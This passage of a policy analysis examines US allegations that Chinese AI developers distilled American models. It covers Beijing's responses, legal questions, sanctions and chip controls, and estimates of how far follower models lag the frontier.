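### The Chinese replies

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", according to Uren. The Ministry of Commerce gave a fuller reply on 9 September, the day after the joint advisory. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) report that a ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers around the world, including American ones, use so that models can learn from one another, and said that calling it an attack reflects American anxiety and a double standard. The spokesperson also accused Washington of trying to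 monopolise computing power and suppress competition, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext for acting against Chinese companies. Chen and Li add that the advisory provided no evidence.

In July the ministry had said that many American companies had used Chinese models for distillation. American researchers have done so, including the groups that trained Sky-T1 and SERA on output from Alibaba's and Zhipu's models. Thinking Machines Lab drew on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 for its model Inkling. Nearly 200 American start-ups have urged their government not to cut off access to open Chinese models, according to Chen and Li.

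But the Chinese developers published those models' parameters for others to use, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell access on terms that restrict using it to train competitors. SCSP treats authorisation as the key distinction. American use of Chinese models doesn't answer the charge that developers used American models without permission. It is a good argument against the view that distillation is wrong in itself, but the agencies' advisory accepts distillation as a legitimate technique.

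The double-standards argument about copyright is harder for American companies to answer. CyberScoop noted in its report on the advisory that these companies still face lawsuits over their own training data.

### Terms of use and the law

The Straits Times reports that distillation is not illegal. OpenAI's terms bar customers, with some exceptions, from using its outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic's terms require permission to train a competing system. Either company can close the account of a customer who breaks its terms, or sue for breach of contract. But suing a company in another country is slow, and breaking a contract is not usually a crime.

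American officials have tried to present the worst cases of distillation as theft of intellectual property. At meetings in Chengdu in July, Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that collecting a model's outputs might sometimes count as theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that sanctions "will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to intellectual property theft. He also mentioned the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations on it.

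It is unclear where ordinary use ends and theft begins. American copyright law protects human authors, so it is unlikely to cover text that Claude wrote by itself. A claim that a distiller stole trade secrets would be weak for answers that Anthropic sells to any paying customer, and stronger for reasoning traces that it tries to hide. Deceiving a company to obtain access might also be an offence, whatever the customer did with the answers. One person told Reuters that some Chinese developers have asked the industry regulator in Beijing how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection for training.

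Congress could authorise penalties before courts settle the question. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act was introduced on 15 April, according to The Next Web, and advanced through the House Foreign Affairs Committee a week later. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them.

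### Access, training and improvement

The main accusers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have a commercial interest in being believed because they compete with cheaper Chinese models. Anthropic has also long supported export controls on chips. In February it argued that observers had wrongly taken rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls don't work, because the progress depended "in significant part" on American models. It added that distilling at scale requires advanced chips. That second argument is weak for fine-tuning, which needs little chip time, but stronger for the reinforcement learning that often follows. Anthropic's counts may still be accurate, but its commercial interest is a good reason for an independent party to check them.

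The evidence that Chinese developers collected outputs is fairly strong. Anthropic, OpenAI and the three agencies all report it, and Anthropic says it linked some of the activity to Moonshot through metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff there. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, but most of its reply defended distillation as normal.

There is less evidence that the collected text was used to train particular models. Anthropic says Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it has not published data that would let others check this. Anthropic also says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. If so, Anthropic may have been able to see both how much text SenseTime collected and how it used that text.

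Nobody has publicly shown how much distillation improved any of these models. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains in agentic work, coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it did not publish the results. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

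Zhipu's difficulties in late 2026 give a rough indication of the effect. The company planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, cites one unnamed person who said better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. If so, Zhipu relied on American models' outputs enough for their loss to disrupt its schedule. But GLM-5.5 was designed to have about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released that month, and a jump of that size could cause delays by itself. The delay also doesn't show how much worse the model would have been without distillation.

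Chan, the Brookings fellow, told VOA that measures against distillation probably affect some Chinese developers sooner, because they affect the post-training used for intermediate releases. He expects limits on remote computing power to have a major effect on the large pretraining runs that flagship models need.

### Sanctions and the November summit

By early December 2026 the United States had threatened sanctions over distillation but apparently had not imposed any. It had instead tightened its chip controls. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, whether or not those companies distil American models. Under guidance issued on 1 December, some operators already supplying such computing power must get permission by 17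 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Earlier that week China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures against the new chip restrictions. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December, before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

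## Whether followers are held behind the frontier

The US government wants its chip controls and its measures against distillation to keep Chinese developers behind. Some analysts think that developers that copy their rivals would stay behind anyway. That view combines three claims: that a student model can't exceed its teacher, that a follower always trails the leader by some amount of time, and that the delay grows. One can be true while another is false. A student could beat its teacher while its own developer still trailed, if the teacher's developer had a newer model by then. A follower could also stay six months behind indefinitely, without the delay growing.

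### Whether a student can beat its teacher

Imitation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. A student that matched them perfectly would make the teacher's mistakes as often as the teacher does. More examples bring the student closer to that point but not past it. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that some experts compare Chinese developers to a water-skier, who can at times move faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it.

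Developers rarely rely on imitation alone, though. Suppose a teacher solves a hard problem half the time. If a distiller asks it four times, the chance of at least one correct answer is 94 per cent (1 − 0.5^4), and a student trained only on correct answers could solve the problem more often than its teacher. Filtering out wrong answers requires a reliable way to check them, and it doesn't help with problems the teacher never solves.

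A distiller can also combine teachers. If one model solves 80 per cent of programming tasks and 50 per cent of math problems, and another does the reverse, a student that learned each subject from the better teacher could approach 80 per cent on both. In their September advisory, the American agencies alleged that DeepSeek used outputs from Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. Leading developers face the same restrictions in one another's terms of use, so a follower willing to break them may have a wider choice of teachers than a leader does.

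Reinforcement learning removes the limit more completely. The developer scores the student's attempts with tests or known answers, so the teacher's ability no longer matters. The student's progress then depends on its developer's chips, environments and checkers.

Lambert's example of Claude Sonnet overtaking Claude Opus, which he thinks happened with Sonnet 3.5, involved distillation within one company. In Interconnects, he attributes the overtaking to fast iteration and high-quality data. A developer can train a smaller model more often, so its latest small model may use methods that came too late for its last large one. Something similar seems to have happened in 2025. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 147.2 in September, against 144.7 for Opus 4.1, released eight weeks earlier. Eight weeks later, Opus 4.5 scored 149.9. The error ranges overlap, and the scores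 don't show whether Anthropic distilled Sonnet 4.5 from an Opus model, but they show that such a lead can be short.

An outside follower could pass a particular teacher model in the same way, by releasing its student later and training it with more RL. Passing the teacher's owner is much harder, because the owner is training its next model in the meantime.

### How long a follower should trail

The compute gap and the rate of catch-up progress give a rough estimate of the lag. Suppose a leader trains a model with F operations and a follower can afford F ÷ R. If the compute needed to reach that capability falls by a factor of g each year, it is F ÷ g^t after t years. The follower can afford to match the model when

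F ÷ g^t = F ÷ R, so g^t = R and t = ln R ÷ ln g

A tenfold compute gap gives a lag of exactly one year if the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year. The table uses estimates of catch-up progress from earlier studies. The last column divides the gap by three to represent the several-fold saving that Epoch AI thinks distillation may bring.

| Estimate of catch-up progress | Yearly fall in compute (g) | Lag at a tenfold gap | Lag if distillation cuts the gap threefold |
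|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 25 months | 13 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 15 months | 8 months |
| Scher, median | 16 times | 10 months | 5 months |
| Scher, weighted average | 60 times | 7 months | 3.5 months |

The 5 and 3.5 months in the last column count distillation twice, because Scher's rates already include it. The correct figures for his rows are 10 and 7 months. Dividing the gap to account for distillation is reasonable for the estimate by Ho and colleagues, which excludes known distilled models. That leaves a range of about 7 to 13 months for a follower that distils.

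The formula assumes that the follower's budget stays fixed while the follower waits, which may not hold. If the budget doubles every year, the lag at Ho and colleagues' rate falls from 15 months to 11. The formula also assumes that the gap in final training runs equals the gap in total compute budgets, which seems roughly true at present. Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and, speculatively, 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, an elevenfold gap.

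The assumption that the leader used its compute as efficiently as anyone could at the time is less safe. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 scored 142.2 on Epoch AI's index, against 142.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an estimated eighth of the compute. It came out three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the formula gives a lag of about six months even at Scher's fastest rate. Either Anthropic's training was less efficient than DeepSeek's or one of the compute estimates is wrong.

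The formula also ignores the time needed to train a model and prepare it for release. That time lengthens a follower's real lag, but leaders take time to release models too, so comparing release dates understates their advantage.

### Measured lags

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The gap was 8 points on its index. In October 2025 it had reported an average lag of about three months (*Open-weight models*).

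UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that these models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months. On 70 short hacking tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and says its setup probably underestimates the open models slightly. In October, Epoch AI put Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in hacking.

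How far a model appears to lag the frontier can depend heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI had committed to its nine tests in advance, and two were not public. On one of the private tests, which asks a model to rewrite software in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. On public contest math, V4 scored slightly higher than Opus. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. According to the same analysis, private tests can exaggerate the gap if the open model is run through a hosting company that serves it badly.

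Kimi K3 prompted the broadest claims that followers had caught up. Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. In Moonshot's own results, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work and none tested hacking or serious math. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

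According to scaling01, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, 58 per cent of which comes from agentic and short programming tasks. On Epoch AI's index, which accounts for test difficulty, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. That estimate used a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3. K3's score later rose to 158, but Fable 5's had also risen, from 160 to 163, so the gap between them barely changed.

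| Test | Follower | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, calculated by scaling01 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Benchmarks DeepSeek reported, according to CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 2 |
| Epoch AI's index, average from January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 |
| Epoch AI's index, calculated by scaling01 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| UK AISI's hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
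| Epoch AI's hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |

Gaps in percentages are harder to interpret. An 8-point gap on Epoch AI's index is only about 5 per cent of the leader's score, yet it corresponds to four months. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that Chinese models trailed by 6 per cent in June, compared with an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that by late November the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Part of that 28 per cent gap is due to a recent change in Artificial Analysis's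 tests.

All these figures measure how long ago the leaders had what the follower has now. The formula instead gives the time until a follower reaches what the leaders have now, which is longer if the delay is growing. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Extrapolating from each company's past scores, scaling01 expected Moonshot to match it about 8.6 months later and Zhipu about 8.8 months later. The uncertainty range for the two together was about 6.6 to 12.5 months.

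The measured lags are mostly shorter than the formula predicts. For a follower with a tenth of the compute, a four-month lag would require the compute needed for a given capability to fall 1,000-fold a year, far above any of the central estimates. A seven-month lag would require a 52-fold fall. An eight-month lag fits Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate if distillation cuts the compute gap threefold. So the longer lags, which come from tests that developers had less chance to prepare for, roughly match the formula, though the estimates of g are too uncertain for this to be strong evidence. The shorter lags are probably partly due to followers' skill at tuning models to public benchmarks.

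### Whether the delay grows

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that efficiency gains spread old capabilities without closing the gap between followers and the frontier. Suppose that a model which cost $100 million to train last year now costs $10 million. A developer with $10 million can match last year's frontier (the "access effect"), but a developer that still spends $100 million gets a model that would have cost $1 billion with last year's methods (the "performance effect").

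In this model, the lag stays the same if leaders and followers make equal efficiency gains, but it grows if the compute gap grows. Pilz and colleagues observe that the largest investors have increased their spending much faster than others and keep some of their advances secret. Each doubling of R adds ln 2 ÷ ln g years to the lag, which is about 4.6 months at Ho and colleagues' rate and 2 months at Scher's fastest rate.

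The compute gap has probably not doubled every year so far. In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that the overall gap between American and Chinese developers had changed little, although the gap in training runs had grown somewhat. It expected leading American companies soon to have data centres costing tens of billions of dollars each, with millions of chips, while export controls and weak domestic chip production held Chinese companies back. Epoch AI also quoted Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. He was in a good position to know how his own company compared, but he also had reason to want more chips and government support.

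Original research also takes more compute than it used to. American companies now devote over half their computing resources to RL-related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. A follower can avoid some of that compute use by distilling the resulting skills, but only after the leader releases the model. To find the next method first, it would also have to run the experiments that fail.

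Leaders may also pull away because their models speed up their research. Suppose a leader's models make its progress 1.5 times as fast, and a follower six months behind gets no such help. After a year, the leader has made 18 months of progress at the old pace and the follower has made 12, so the gap has grown from six months to 12. Epoch AI thought in April that these gains were noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

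This example makes the follower's position unrealistically bad, because followers can use strong models too. K3 and Fable 5 were the two best models on a test of writing GPU kernels, the low-level code that makes experiments run faster, according to scaling01. A follower can also buy access to the leader's released models, and it has comparable models of its own some months later. The leader's remaining advantages are running more copies, which takes chips, and using its best models before anyone else can. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos from 24 February 2026, and customers could first buy the comparable Fable 5 on 9 June, 15 weeks later. If each generation of models speeds up research more than the last, a 15-week head start becomes more valuable with each generation.

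Followers eventually catch up on tasks with a maximum useful performance, because the leader has little room left to improve. Pilz and colleagues give the example of recognising handwritten digits, where accuracy passed 99 per cent in the early 2000s. Many ordinary business tasks may have a similar ceiling, and on those tasks price matters more than a small difference in ability. UK AISI estimates that a long simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 Pro got less far. But in direct competition, such as trading or litigation, even a small lead can bring most of the reward.

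Epoch AI also argues that catching up makes overtaking easier. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs a private tenfold efficiency gain to match the leader. If distillation and copying have already reduced its disadvantage to threefold, a private threefold gain is enough. Such gains are rare, and the best recent candidate, reasoning models, came from OpenAI. A follower that made such a gain would lose most of the advantage within months if it published the method, as Chinese developers often do.

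The measurements don't show a clear trend. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models rose from three months to four, while UK AISI's estimated range for the lag in hacking fell. scaling01 found that Anthropic's scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 18 points a year without Mythos and 25 with it. Zhipu's rose by 16, and OpenAI's and Moonshot's by 14 each. At those rates, the Chinese companies are losing ground to Anthropic but not to OpenAI. On the Artificial Analysis index, the same method projects that Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027.

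### If the leaders slow down

How fast followers would catch up if leaders slowed down has become a policy question. According to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that American companies can slow their work only by as much as their lead over China. The present lag is a poor guide to how fast followers would catch up, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from domestic chips, talent and data, and those that depend on the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased RL environments, espionage and the use of American models.

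How quickly a follower catches up when the leaders slow down depends on how much of its speed comes from them. Suppose the follower is six months behind and the leaders halve their speed. If the follower keeps its full speed, it catches up in a year. If it loses a third of its speed because it no longer has access to the leaders' work, it gains only one month in every six and needs three years. If the leaders stopped completely, catching up would take six months in the first case and nine in the second.

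The dependence also weakens as the follower gets close. Once it has matched the best American model, it has no better model to distil and no proven method left to copy, so it has to do its own research with its own chips. During a pause, a follower could therefore catch up much more easily than it could pull far ahead. That may not reassure someone who thinks any loss of the lead is dangerous. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

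### What would happen if access ended

If Chinese models depend on American ones as heavily as Anthropic and the White House have claimed, ending access should noticeably slow Chinese developers. Researchers put the gap between the two countries' models at three to six months. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates in Hindustan Times that it could almost double without distillation, and Tom's Hardware suggests that it could grow to nine months.

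The lag formula can be used to check Khan's figure. Whatever the value of g, ending distillation doubles the lag if distillation had cut the compute gap to its square root. For a tenfold gap, this means distillation had reduced the compute a follower needs by a factor of about 3.2, close to Epoch AI's several-fold guess. If the factor were only 1.5, ending distillation would lengthen the lag by about a fifth, so a follower five months behind would end up about six months behind. Khan's forecast therefore depends on the same uncertain factor as the rest of the argument and can't confirm its size.

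Beren Millidge, a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that also uses distillation, doubts that cutting off distillation would hamper Chinese developers massively. He thinks distilled data mainly helps a model get started, and that the large gains come afterwards from RL on its own attempts. He says the usual obstacles in RL are building varied environments and reliable checkers, which a developer has to do for itself anyway. Without outside examples, a developer could sample many of its model's attempts, fine-tune the model on the successful ones, and repeat.

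That fallback is affordable only where the model already succeeds fairly often. At R1-Zero's cost of about 4 cents an attempt, collecting 100,000 successes would take about $400,000 if one attempt in 100 succeeded and $40 million if one in 10,000 did. Attempts at agentic tasks usually cost more. R1-Zero, Millidge's best evidence, comes from math and code, where the base model already had some success. On agentic tasks, Raoof and colleagues' small model needed to imitate a stronger model first, but the stronger model was open-weight, so no American company can withdraw it.

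So losing access would probably hurt developers most in newer skills where no good open-weight teacher exists, and least in math. It would also affect only future models, because a model that has already learned from Claude keeps what it learned. Kratsios's phrase "fragile foundations" therefore describes a developer's next release better than its current one.

Ending access might also lose Anthropic 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. The article suggests that American developers may regret shutting out their rivals if they succeed, and reports that Chinese researchers already doubt that relying on distillation is wise. Developers that had to build their own environments and pay their own experts would be harder to hold back later.

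Events in 2027 may not show who is right. The new American rules on rented computing power took effect soon after Anthropic tightened its safeguards, so if Chinese models fall further behind, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it.

### What this implies for chip export controls

According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, distillation could undercut chip controls because Chinese developers can build on American models when they can't buy enough American chips. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for the controls. Both are partly right, because controls can hardly prevent fine-tuning on another model's answers, but they do limit the pretraining and RL that a follower still has to do.

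As a rough estimate from the formula, at Ho and colleagues' rate, halving a follower's compute would lengthen its lag by 4.6 months, and ending a threefold saving from distillation would lengthen it by 7.4 months. But chip controls also limit experiments, RL and the number of customers a company can serve, none of which the formula includes. They are probably also easier to enforce than limits on distillation. Lambert thinks that preventing distillation altogether is almost impossible because access is so widespread, and that restricting chip sales would have far more effect.

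The two measures reinforce each other. A developer that loses its teacher needs more attempts of its own to learn the same skill, and a developer short of chips gains more from a teacher. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that China keeps up only with American help, since the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, yet Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. For a 16-fold gap, the formula gives a lag of 8 months even at Scher's fastest rate and 12 months at his median. American chips, American models and Chinese engineering could each explain part of the difference between these lags and the observed one.

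Controls may become less effective over time. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run, when China may make better chips of its own. Smuggling and cloud rental could also supply more compute.

Even effective controls only delay the spread of a capability, because the access effect continues to reduce the compute needed to reproduce it. Pilz and colleagues therefore judge the value of the delay by how developers and governments use it, such as by testing new models for dangerous abilities and preparing defences before others can build them. By UK AISI's estimate, they have between four and seven months to do this for hacking.
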